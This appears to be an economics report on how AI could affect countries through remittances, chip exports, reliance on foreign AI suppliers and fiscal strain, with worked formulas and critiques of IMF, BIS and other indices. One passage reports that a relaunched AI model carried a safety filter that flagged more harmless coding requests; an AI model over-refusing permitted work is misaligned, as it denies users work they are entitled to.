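Tajikistan exports little office work, and its direct exposure score of 0.222 puts it in the 21st percentile of the countries that Murugan and colleagues rank. But Tajiks working abroad sent home $6.8 billion in 2024, equal to 47.9% of GDP. About 79% of that money comes from Russia, whose direct exposure score is 0.298. Murugan and colleagues reason that if AI reduces what people earn in Russia, Tajik families will receive less. Their adjusted score for Tajikistan is 0.300, about the level of a country in the 75th percentile.

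Their appendix lists the ingredients: the World Bank's total for remittances, its estimate of the share that comes from each host country, and each host country's exposure score. The adjusted score matches this formula:

r = Σ(w × n)

Here w is a host country's share of the remittances and n is its exposure score. Russia contributes 0.79 × 0.298 = 0.235. The other hosts send the remaining 21%, which would bring the total to 0.300 if their exposure scores averaged about 0.31. That average is plausible because Germany, one of these hosts, scores 0.333.

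On this reading, 0.300 is the average exposure of the places the money comes from. It leaves out the work that people do in Tajikistan. A score for the country's whole income would have to combine the two, and weighting remittances by their share of GDP gives

0.521 × 0.222 + 0.479 × 0.300 = 0.26

No choice of host countries could raise this mixture to 0.300, because the hosts would have to average 0.385 and the most exposed countries in the ranking score only 0.37.

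Even 0.26 is a little high because GDP excludes remittances, the money people receive from relatives abroad. Tajikistan receives $47.90 in remittances for every $100 of GDP, so they make up 47.9 / 147.9 = 32% of the combined total. That weight gives a score of 0.25, and Tajikistan moves from the bottom quarter of the ranking to somewhere near the middle.

Murugan and colleagues find that 18 of the 19 countries with remittances above 10% of GDP become more exposed after the adjustment. If the adjusted score is the host countries' average, this is mostly because migrants move to richer countries, which have more office jobs.

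The remittance data are rough, too. Nobody tracks every transfer, so the World Bank divides each country's total among source countries according to where its migrants live, and the latest breakdown is for 2021. The totals also change quickly. The World Bank's *Tajikistan Economic Update 2025* (2025) reports that remittances rose from 39% of GDP in 2023 to 49% in 2024.

A more serious problem is that migrants do not have average jobs. An older Eurasianet article describes the Tajiks who work abroad as mostly young men in Russia, often on construction sites. Chatbots can do little of a bricklayer's work. Suppose 70% of the migrants are builders with an exposure score of 0.15, and the other 30% have jobs with Russia's average score of 0.298. The migrants' average is then 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.298 = 0.19, lower than the score for people working in Tajikistan, so counting remittances would make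 the country look less exposed.

The whole host economy still matters, because a builder's wages depend on whether Russians can afford new flats, and many people who buy flats work in offices. In *External Demand, Domestic Monetary Conditions, and Remittance Dynamics in Nepal*, Malla (2026) used annual data from 1993 to 2024 and found that Nepal's remittances rise relative to GDP when demand in the host countries is strong. Thirty-two years of data from one country is a small sample, but the relationship is what one would expect. The IMF's *Growth-Remittance Spillover Analysis* traces an earlier shock to Tajikistan through the same channel.

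An exposure score is a poor measure of host demand, however, because it doesn't show whether AI would raise or lower that demand. If AI made Russia richer, Russians might order more buildings and Tajik migrants would earn more. If it put Russian office workers out of work, they might buy fewer flats, and some might compete for jobs on building sites. A government in Dushanbe would learn more from separate estimates of how far machines could do its migrants' jobs and how AI might change Russia's growth. Better robots would sharply raise the first estimate.

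### The boom in AI hardware

The AI boom has so far raised income in some Asian countries. Data centre builders buy much of their equipment, including chips, memory and servers, from Asia. Georgieva describes the boom as a positive demand shock that has raised growth in the short run, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware. In August 2026 she said that the effects on a country depended partly on its "position in the AI chain" (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026).

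According to INSEAD Knowledge, Taiwan produces about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Several South-East Asian countries depend on Taiwan for work. In 2024 it sent them almost $40 billion of semiconductors and components, about 80% of which went to Singapore and Malaysia. Malaysia mostly assembles, tests and packages chips made by others, then re-exports them. Singapore also makes chips, but in foreign-owned factories.

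These countries would suffer if the spending stopped. American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, committed more than $300 billion to AI investment in 2025 and $690 billion in 2026. If they just returned to the 2025 level, their spending would fall by about 57%. That could happen even if AI kept improving, for instance if the companies had built enough data centres for the time being.

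A crash is also possible. Georgieva points out that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years, so the boom is increasingly financed by debt. These companies also invest in AI developers, which spend the money on using the companies' data centres. If developers' earnings disappointed investors, several cloud companies could cut their orders at once.

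Hardware exporters also face a risk unrelated to a crash. The US government wants American factories to make half of the chips the country needs. If it succeeded, work in Malaysia could decline even as demand for AI continued to grow.

### Measuring reliance on foreign buyers

The simplest measure of a country's reliance on foreign buyers is exports divided by GDP. INSEAD Knowledge gives 60% for Thailand, 70% for Malaysia, 90% for Vietnam and 175% for Singapore. Because the ratio can exceed 100%, it does not measure the share of a country's income that comes from exports.

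Suppose a plant in Malaysia imports an unfinished chip from Taiwan for $80, tests and packages it, and sells it back to a Taiwanese server maker for $100. The server goes to a data centre in Texas. Malaysia's statistics show $100 of exports, but the country has earned $20. They also show a sale to Taiwan, although the order depends on a buyer in Texas.

*Measuring Exposure and Vulnerability to International Trade Shocks* (Arvis, Burman and colleagues, 2025) makes both criticisms of trade as a share of GDP, the measure of openness in Briguglio's Economic Vulnerability Index. It proposes indicators built from input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. An economist can use such a table to start from the final buyer and work backwards through the chain of suppliers.

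The standard calculation has two ingredients. One is f, the list of everything that foreign households, governments and investors buy for their own use. The other is A, a table of the inputs that each industry needs to produce a dollar's worth of output. To supply f, industries must also produce its inputs, which are Af, the inputs to those inputs, A²f, and so on:

output needed = f + Af + A²f + … = (I − A)⁻¹f

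I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The final step is to multiply each industry's output by the share that goes to wages, profits and taxes, and add up the results for one country. Dividing by GDP gives the share of the country's income that depends on foreign buyers, which cannot exceed 100%. In the example, the calculation assigns $20 to Malaysia and traces it to Texas.

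Arvis and colleagues call this reliance "exposure" and use "vulnerability" for the risk that comes with it. A country is vulnerable if it could not easily find other buyers. They look at how concentrated its trade is, how much that trade fluctuates and how complicated the transport is. Outsourced office work needs no physical transport, so it would appear less vulnerable on the last measure. Goods in Asian supply chains cross a border six times on average before they are finished, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

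### AI-exposed exports as a share of GDP

The same reasoning gives a simple measure of how much of a country's export income AI could affect:

E = Σ(X × a × v) / GDP

X is what the country earns from exporting a product or service, a is the share of those sales that AI could affect, and v is the share of each dollar of sales that stays in the country as income. The sum covers all of the country's exports.

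For the Philippines, X is the outsourcing industry's $40.3 billion. The value of a is 1, on the assumption that AI could affect every contract in some way. Most of an outsourcing company's costs are local wages, but it also buys foreign software and equipment, so v is assumed to be 0.85. With a GDP of roughly $490 billion, E is 40.3 × 1 × 0.85 / 490, or 7.0%. The table compares this with an invented country, F, that packages chips.

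| | Philippines, outsourcing | Country F, chip packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Exports (X) | $40.3 billion | $120 billion |
| Share that AI could affect (a) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share that stays in the country (v) | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| GDP | $490 billion | $400 billion |
| Exports as a share of GDP | 8.2% | 30% |
| AI-exposed exports as a share of GDP | 7.0% | 3.8% |

F relies on its industry almost four times as much as the Philippines does on outsourcing by ordinary export figures, but the Philippines is nearly twice as reliant when measured by income that AI could affect. Unlike the national exposure score, this second measure accounts for the foreign currency that call-centre workers bring in.

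The value of a is the hardest to choose. If AI could affect only half of the outsourcing contracts, the Philippines would score 3.5%. Researchers could base a on the exposure scores of the occupations that produce each export, though export statistics would first have to separate call centres from banking and software.

E is the upper limit on the direct loss, so a forecast also needs an estimate of how far sales will fall. If prices in Philippine outsourcing dropped by the 3% to 4% that Nomura expects for Indian IT, the country would lose about 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP. If half the contracts disappeared, it would lose 3.5%. F would lose about 2.1% if orders for AI hardware fell by 57%. These figures exclude losses to the shops and landlords that depend on the workers' wages, so the full effect would be larger.

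Any total that combines exports of services and hardware should show each separately, because the same event can move them in opposite directions. Rapid progress in AI would threaten call centres but bring more orders to chip plants. A collapse in AI investment would hurt chip plants and might delay losses at call centres. The Philippines does both kinds of work, so a gain in one could offset part of a loss in the other, which is not possible in a country that has only one of them.

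## Dependence on foreign AI suppliers

A call centre in Manila may serve American customers with an AI model that it rents from an American company. It earns foreign income from the customers but imports the model. Banks, hospitals and ministries in most countries also rent AI from foreign companies, so a shock to an AI platform can affect a country that exports no office work.

### How a platform shock unfolds

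A firm usually connects its software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends each request to the model on the supplier's computers and returns the answer. Many firms buy this access through the cloud company that already stores their data. Leaving the supplier becomes harder over the following months as staff write and test instructions for that particular model, train colleagues to use it and retire the system it replaced.

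Then something changes abroad. The supplier raises its price, withdraws an old model, tightens its rules or suffers an outage, or its government forbids the export. The firm has to pay more, switch to another model or do the work by hand. If access stops, the loss is roughly

loss = g × t + g × (1 − q) × (T − t)

The loss from a cut-off depends on how much AI saves firms each day after fees, how long the cut-off lasts, how quickly firms can switch to a replacement, and how much of the saving the replacement delivers. Suppose AI saves a country's firms $10 million a day and a cut-off lasts 18 days. If firms take two days to switch to a model that delivers 90% of the saving, they lose $20 million before the switch and $16 million after it, or $36 million in total. If they cannot switch, they lose $180 million.

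Anthropic's cut-off of Fable 5 in June 2026 affected Americans as well as foreigners because the US order took effect at once and the company could not check its customers' nationality, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety filter that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Subscribers could use it within their plans for another week and then had to buy credits.

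The episode proved that a government can cut off its allies, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a cut-off does. Fable 5 was three days old, so few firms can have depended on it, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the company's other models stayed available.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied open-source developers, found a 6.4% drop over the whole ban. The two results are consistent, since losing half the output on two of about 20 working days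 is an average loss of 5%.

Programmers in Italy recovered quickly from the 2023 ChatGPT ban partly because they had alternatives. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard still worked there. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools that get around internet blocks. Such tools help when a user's own government blocks a service, but they are useless when the supplier has switched it off for everyone. A programmer who used a chatbot as an aid in 2023 could also do without it more easily than a bank that has since built its claims system around one.

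A supplier can raise its price only by as much as it would cost the customer to switch. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year, an equally good rival charges the same, and switching would cost $60,000 in rewriting and testing. Over three years, the supplier could add almost $20,000 a year before the firm would save money by switching. So far competition has pushed prices down. Quach and Huang report that the price of a given level of capability has fallen by more than 90%, so a large price rise is for now only a risk that comes with having few suppliers.

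### Why AI is not like imported fuel

Foreign AI resembles the imported fuel in Briguglio's index in some ways. Suppliers abroad set the price, a few countries dominate production, and an economy that has reorganised around it cannot easily cut back. But a similar indicator for AI, comparing the import bill with GDP, would leave out most of the risk.

One problem with measuring dependence by spending is that the spending is tiny. Quach and Huang estimated what countries in their region pay OpenAI by multiplying its annual revenue, about $25 billion, by each country's share of ChatGPT's web traffic. The Philippines has 2.33% of the traffic, so it would pay $583 million, or $350 million if only consumer subscriptions count. Either amount is about 0.1% of its GDP. If OpenAI doubled its prices and nobody cut back, the Philippines would pay about another 0.1% of GDP. If the service stopped, the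 country would lose whatever work depended on it, which the spending estimate doesn't measure.

Quach and Huang offer this estimate only as an order of magnitude. It assumes that users everywhere are equally likely to pay and that they spend the same amount, which makes the Philippines a bigger customer than South Korea ($558 million). It also leaves out every other AI company.

A government can stockpile oil for emergencies, but not an AI service that runs on someone else's computers. For example, prepaid credits did not help Fable 5's customers in June.

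A country can store an AI model if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download and keep a copy of such an *open-weight* model, and nobody can take it back. The copy does not run out as oil does, and every ministry can use it at once. The chips it runs on are mostly imported too, but they keep working after delivery, so a country that has bought them is like an importer of machinery rather than of fuel.

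Open-weight models are an imperfect fallback. By Quach and Huang's measure, the best one trailed the best commercial model by four to six months in June 2026. That can be a large gap when AI improves quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between June and November, so a user five months behind would have missed most of that gain. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, or at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, just to load.

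Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are both a more capable and a more politically exposed hedge against dependence on foreign AI suppliers than people commonly assume. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. A government that relies on these models keeps the versions it has already downloaded, but it depends on those companies, and on Beijing, for better ones.

### Capability, control and cost

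In a paper for the regional research office AMRO, Quach and Huang describe five ways to obtain AI. Each step down the table gives the user more control, and most steps also raise the cost.

| How the user gets AI | Capability | Cost | What the user cannot control | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model as a hosted service | Highest | Lowest; subscription or usage fees | Model version, price, availability, content rules | Low-stakes, high-volume work |
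| The same, linked to the user's own data | Highest | Adds data storage and engineering | The same | Institutions with confidential data that can tolerate interruptions |
| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Slightly lower | Adds cloud rental | Origin of the model, the computers, where the data sit | Users who need a version that won't change |
| Open-weight model on domestic computers | Slightly lower | High and mostly fixed | Origin of the model, supply of chips | Payments, official statistics, public records |
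| Model trained at home | Depends on investment | Very high | Supply of chips, gap with the leaders | National programmes |

A bank that keeps its records at home and gives a foreign model access to them has better control of its data, but in a cut-off it loses the service as soon as other customers do. An open-weight model on a foreign cloud is safer in this respect because the bank can move its copy to another cloud.

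Most countries cannot afford to train frontier models themselves. Quach and Huang put the computing cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at about $388 million, and such costs have been doubling or tripling every year. Malaysia has committed about $488 million to a national AI cloud and related measures, which would pay for little more than one such training run. The Philippines gave its AI research centre $5.7 million in 2024, about 1.5% of the cost of Grok 4. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that small and middle-sized powers can control where models run, what data they can access and who governs them, but cannot keep up with the leaders in training.

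Since some dependence is unavoidable, Quach and Huang want governments to make it productive, diversified, measurable and reversible. Productive dependence raises output and skills at home. To diversify, a government can keep its data in portable formats and write the right to leave into its contracts. Reversibility requires what they call a "controllable productivity floor", meaning an open-weight model, computers to run it and staff who can operate it, so that essential services continue at a lower standard if the foreign service stops. They also say governments should test this fallback from time to time, because a downloaded model is of little use as a backup if nobody has connected it to the payments system.

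Diversifying suppliers is difficult because American companies dominate the market. American services receive between 70% and 96% of chatbot traffic in most of the region's economies. Outside China, four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) receive 96% of business spending on language model APIs. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. If the most likely cause is a US government order that covers both, the chance stays close to 10%.

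Small states have even less choice. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, writes that a small country buying a national digital identity system may find only two credible vendors, and that its contract is too small for a global supplier to care about. Its data may already sit in a foreign cloud that it cannot leave without breaking a public service. He recommends that small states bargain and build technical teams together through bodies such as the Caribbean Community. Quach and Huang also favour shared computing and joint purchasing. A regional group would have more bargaining power over price and contract terms, though it could do nothing about an export ban.

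The AMRO paper does not estimate what a cut-off would cost any country, and it presents the dangers as ways harm could occur, not as established effects. Its ladder is most useful for deciding which services belong on which step. For example, a ministry could draft speeches with the best foreign model and run its pension payments on a weaker one that it controls.

### What the suppliers depend on

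AI companies have suppliers of their own. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) uses data up to November 2025 to score the risks to five inputs that six leading developers need, with 1 meaning maximum vulnerability.

| Input | What the score measures | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Concentration among chip makers and designers; share of advanced chip production in one place | 0.40 | 0.854 |
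| Energy | Growth of AI's electricity use and emissions compared with the world's; slowing gains in efficiency | 0.30 | 0.900 |
| Capital | Reliance on cloud companies for money; spending and valuations relative to revenue | 0.15 | 0.525 |
| Talent | Concentration of researchers, papers and patents | 0.10 | 0.537 |
| Data | Models' results on standard tests; training costs relative to revenue | 0.05 | 0.293 |

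The computing score is high because Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips and Nvidia has 86% of the market for AI chips.

Pirrone and colleagues multiply the scores instead of averaging them. They borrow the reasoning from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A data centre with plenty of electricity and no chips produces nothing, so a low risk to the power supply should not cancel out a high risk to the chips. They subtract each score from 1 to get the input's strength, raise that to the power of its weight, and multiply the results:

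V = 1 − (1 − v₁)^α₁ × (1 − v₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − v₅)^α₅

The v's are the scores and the α's are the weights. With two equally weighted inputs, this method can be compared with a plain average and with the UN panel's method of averaging the squares.

| Scores of the two inputs | Plain average | UN method | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
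| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Only multiplication treats the complete loss of one essential input as the loss of everything.

Pirrone and colleagues report a score of 0.82, which they call extreme vulnerability, or 0.55 if every input and indicator has equal weight. Applying their formula to their published scores gives 0.81 and 0.59, so the 0.55 appears to be wrong. Either way, the weights make a large difference, and Pirrone and colleagues describe their chosen weights as preliminary.

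The energy score is the weakest part. AI's electricity use grows by about 15% a year and the world's energy production by 4%, and the rules give the maximum score whenever AI's use grows faster. Any young industry would get that score, even if it used very little power. When Pirrone and colleagues dropped the two indicators they trusted least, the energy score rose to 1 and so did the whole index. They consider this a confirmation, but a score of 1 means that the industry can produce nothing, and AI developers went on to release much better models throughout 2026. Multiplying the scores makes sense when every input is essential, but it lets one badly designed indicator decide the result.

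The index describes the industry and cannot be used to rank countries, but it does point to a risk that all buyers share. If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, every major AI company would run short of chips, so a country would gain little from having contracts with three of them. Computers already installed in the country would keep running.

### How governments describe the risk

Months before the June cut-off, India's finance ministry warned in its annual survey that reliance on foreign companies for AI and digital services could expose the economy to geopolitical shocks, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks of India's Reliance on Foreign AI Platforms* (2026). Services make up more than 60% of India's GDP, and many of them now have AI built in. India had enough foreign currency to pay for over 11 months of imports, but the ministry cautioned that such reserves cannot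 make up for dependence in strategic sectors. Reserves help if a supplier doubles its price, but they cannot buy a service that the supplier's government has forbidden it to sell.

The survey does not call for isolation, which no country could achieve. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) cites research showing that even the United States and China cannot develop AI entirely alone.

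Singapore and Rwanda compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* (IMDA, 2024) for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. It lists what these countries say they lack: money, data, expertise and a home market large enough to spread costs. It suggests dedicated data centres for sensitive uses, such as national security, and cloud services for the rest. AMRO proposed roughly the same division two years later. Finland used only Finnish models when it tested AI for drafting laws, partly to strengthen its autonomy.

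The guide's advice on infrastructure and adoption covers how small states can start using AI, but not what to do if a foreign supplier withdraws. Estonia, one of its examples, aims to use AI throughout its public sector by 2030. Without a tested fallback, meeting that target would also increase what Estonia could lose if a supplier cut off access.

Many governments have since begun building their own alternatives. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. However, Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which used an earlier version of the same data, found that 23 of the 40 national language-model projects that disclosed their method had built at least partly on someone else's open-weight model. Building on such a model saves most of the cost of training and still protects against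 a cut-off, but it leaves the country dependent on foreign developers for large improvements.

### What can be counted now

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as the practical ability to change suppliers, protect data, audit systems, keep essential services running and negotiate acceptable terms. Existing statistics cover little of this.

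| Indicator | Data available now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' shares | Web traffic to chatbots by country | Mixes personal and business use; misses AI built into other software; no figures for several small economies |
| Imports of digital services | World Trade Organization estimates for most countries | No separate category for AI |
| Local computing capacity | Lists of data centres and large chip clusters | Local does not mean locally controlled |
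| Share of AI use on open-weight models | No comparable national figures | Nobody sees what a firm runs on its own machines |
| AI use in essential services | No comparable national figures | Governments would have to survey hospitals, banks and ministries |
| Time needed to switch | No comparable national figures | Only a test can show it |

Import figures can miss AI payments. If a firm in Singapore pays the local branch of Amazon's cloud business in Singapore dollars, the balance of payments does not record the sale, although the branch may later send part of the money abroad. Quach and Huang suggest combining trade data with tax records, business surveys and records of government cloud purchases.

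A country's computing capacity can understate its dependence on foreign suppliers. Foreign companies announced about $286 billion of AI-related investment in the ASEAN+3 economies that AMRO covers between 2022 and 2025, with about 95% of it in factories and data centres and less than 1% in research. A country with many foreign-owned data centres would look well equipped, but its government might have no right to use them in an emergency.

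Concentration among a country's AI suppliers should be measured twice, once by company and once by the government that could stop the company from supplying the country. The usual measure is the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 when there is a single supplier. If three American companies each have a third of the market, concentration is 0.33 by company and 1 by government. If a country used one American, one Chinese and one French service equally, concentration would be 0.33 on both measures.

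*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, rates 12 countries and blocs on their control of AI and their ability to keep it running through a shock, across six areas from energy to models. It places the United States and China at the least dependent end, South Korea and Japan in the middle, and Singapore and Israel among the largely dependent. Briguglio's index also shows Singapore as a rich, well-governed country with little control over what it needs from abroad. Nobody has published a similar comparison for most poor countries. Many would score as highly dependent, but a country that barely uses AI would lose little if foreign suppliers cut it off today.

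The loss depends most on how long switching takes, which a government could measure without waiting for international statistics. It could move one service, such as tax enquiries, to its fallback model for a day each year and record how long the move took and what stopped working.

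## What helps a country absorb an AI shock

A tested fallback model can keep a country's AI services running if a foreign supplier cuts off access, but it doesn't help call-centre workers whose clients have left. They need savings, benefits, other employers and a government with money to spend. Most measures of "AI readiness" cover whether a country could put AI to good use, not whether it has these protections.

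A country's ability to adopt AI can differ from its ability to support displaced workers. A country with fast internet, many engineers and a heavily indebted government could adopt AI within a year but have little money to help the people who lose their jobs. An oil exporter with a large reserve fund and few programmers would gain less from AI but could support its workers for longer.

### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

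The AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) measures a country's ability to gain from AI on a scale from 0 to 1. It has four equally weighted parts. The IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists the indicators in each.

| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, broadband, landlines, reliable post, online public services |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, flexible wages, retraining, social protection |
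| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, bank credit, tariffs, free movement of capital and people |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Laws that adapt to digital business; effective and accountable government |

The IMF rescales each indicator by the min-max method and averages the results within each part of the index, so an indicator counts for less if its part contains many others. Landlines are one of ten indicators in a part that makes up a quarter of the index, which gives them a weight of 2.5%. Retraining has a weight of 2.3%. Retraining and social protection, the two indicators most directly relevant to people who lose their jobs, have a combined weight of 4.5%. The index does not include government debt or savings.

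Singapore scores highest, at 0.80, followed by Denmark at 0.78 and the United States and the Netherlands at 0.77. When the index came out, Fox News reported that South Sudan scored lowest, at 0.11, followed by Afghanistan (0.13), the Central African Republic (0.18) and Somalia (0.20). In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the scores of countries that had less than a quarter of the data for any one part of the index. This removed South Sudan, Afghanistan and Somalia, leaving the Central African Republic last. It also removed the Maldives and Uzbekistan, the most and least vulnerable countries on Briguglio's Economic Vulnerability Index.

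The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, because many of its indicators come from opinion surveys. The scores are also getting old. When *Who Can Change Course* (2026) retrieved them in October 2026, they were still for 2023.

### What the IMF model forecasts

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, use the index to forecast how much each region could gain over ten years. They start with total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment:

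G = (P × E) / (P₀ × E₀) × A × G₀

G is a region's productivity gain from AI, P is its preparedness, and E is its exposure, the share of its workers in highly exposed jobs. P₀, E₀ and G₀ are the same figures for a benchmark country. A measures access to chips, data and AI models, and equals 1 when access is unrestricted. For the United States, the formula gives a gain of 1.5% over the decade in a cautious scenario and 4.3% in an optimistic one.

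In the sector that serves domestic customers, such as shops, schools and hospitals, most of the gap in productivity gains between low-income countries and the United States comes from preparedness. In low-income countries, 47% of the sector's workers are highly exposed and preparedness is 0.35, compared with 67% and 0.77 in the United States. The productivity gain in low-income countries is therefore (0.47 × 0.35) / (0.67 × 0.77), or 32% of the American one. It would be 70% if only exposure differed.

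Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of the world economy in which firms invest, households save and regions trade. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Region | Preparedness | Cautious scenario | Optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies, such as Japan and Britain | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
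| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia and Russia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American figures, 1.9% and 5.6%. China is well prepared but gains less than Europe because more of its workers are in factories. World GDP would rise by 1.3% or nearly 4%, depending on the scenario. Even the optimistic scenario falls far short of transformative AI. Cerutti and colleagues note that it adds about as much to annual American productivity growth as information technology did between 1995 and 2006.

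The optimistic scenario has two variations. In one, export controls or a shortage of chips halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in every emerging market except China. Those countries' GDP gains shrink by about one percentage point, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lose more than the poorest countries because they had more to gain from full access. In the other variation, emerging Asia reaches Malaysia's preparedness (0.63), the other emerging markets reach Chile's (0.59) and low-income countries reach 0.48. The gap with the rich countries narrows but remains large.

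The model cannot show which countries AI might harm, because its formula gives every region a gain and makes a more exposed workforce an advantage in every case. It assumes that workers move between sectors without friction, nobody becomes unemployed, and foreigners own none of a country's firms. It also classes administrative and support services, which include call centres, as serving only domestic customers, so it treats much of the industry that earns the Philippines $40 billion a year abroad as a domestic service.

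### The BIS simulation

*Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, presents a similar exercise for 70 countries. In its scenario, AI adds 0.5% a year to American productivity for a decade, and other countries benefit according to their industries and preparedness. GDP in advanced economies rises by over two percentage points more than in emerging ones. The difference would be less than one point if every country closed half of its preparedness gap with the United States.

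The IMF and the BIS both forecast that rich countries will gain more from AI, but the forecasts are not independent. Both use the AIPI and the exposure measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, so an error in either measure would affect both forecasts in the same way.

The *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 121* finds that output rises in every sector, but jobs move towards construction and healthcare and away from mining and agriculture. Exposure to AI doesn't explain this pattern, since construction and agriculture are both among the least exposed sectors. Jobs probably shift this way because people and firms spend more of any extra income on buildings and medical care than on food. Exposure scores are therefore a poor guide to where displaced workers would end up.

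The simulation holds total employment constant, so a farm worker who leaves farming always finds another job. Gambacorta and colleagues warn that actual outcomes may be worse, because informal workers, who have no contract or social insurance, are more likely to lose their work to automation and have less chance to retrain. In the short run, these risks may outweigh the gains in emerging markets.

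### Debt, benefits and retraining

Georgieva told the IMF's annual meeting in October 2026 that governments' ability to manoeuvre "is impaired by a heavy load of public debt" (Xinhua, *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom*, 2026). A government that spends much of its revenue on interest has little left for benefits when an export industry shrinks, and lenders may charge it more just when it needs to borrow. Georgieva wants countries to rebuild their reserves now, but the quickest savings may come from cutting the training and benefits that displaced workers would need.

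Unemployment insurance helps mainly by letting people who lose their jobs keep paying for rent and food, which also protects the shops and landlords who depend on them. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews a Danish study in which households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the lost income. Longer unemployment insurance did little to improve people's next job. Nine extra weeks raised later wages by 0.5% in Austria, while an extension in Germany lowered them.

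A lump sum can help more with job security. In another study, displaced workers were 19% less likely to have a permanent job within a year and 12% less likely after five years. The drop was significantly smaller for those who received a lump sum, especially if they had been short of cash.

Unemployment insurance usually covers people with formal jobs, and much of the workforce in poorer countries is self-employed. A cash transfer to poor households would reach more of these workers, but it would miss a laid-off bookkeeper whose family is not yet poor.

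The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* points to Malaysia as an example of how to fund retraining. A levy there makes companies pay for training their workers, so the money does not depend on the government's budget. Retraining has limits, however. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which older people who had lost their jobs were less likely than younger ones to retrain, move or change occupation.

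### When the tax base shrinks

AI can also reduce the revenue that pays for these programmes. The Irish Times' *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" for jobs and taxes and warned that it could shift the economy from labour towards capital. Wages are easy to tax because employers can deduct the tax before paying them. Profits are harder to tax, especially if the company that earns them is abroad.

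In the invented country A, AI displaces 100,000 of a million workers. Each worker earned $10,000 a year and paid 20% of it in tax, so wage taxes raised $2 billion of the government's $4 billion in revenue. The government now loses $200 million a year in tax and spends $500 million a year on benefits, which are set at half the old wage. That leaves the budget $700 million a year worse off, or 17.5% of its former revenue.

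Tax on employers' higher profits replaces only part of the lost wage tax. If employers switch to a foreign AI service at $9,000 per job, they save $100 million. A 20% tax on that saving raises $20 million, a tenth of the lost wage tax. The other $900 million of the former wage bill goes to the supplier, which may pay its taxes in the United States.

The government's loss shrinks as displaced workers find new jobs, though not to zero if those jobs pay less. If the displaced workers in country A all found jobs at 60% of their old wage, the government would save the $500 million in benefits but still lose $80 million in tax. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reports that Georgieva expects the overall effect on employment to be positive, but that she also describes young people serving coffee who would once have gone into routine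 professional jobs.

A country can also depend on taxes from a few multinational companies. In 2023, Ireland collected about €88 billion in tax, of which about €24 billion was corporation tax. Ten companies paid roughly half of that corporation tax, or about 14% of all tax revenue. If their taxable profits in Ireland halved, the government would lose about 7% of its tax revenue, even if no Irish worker lost a job.

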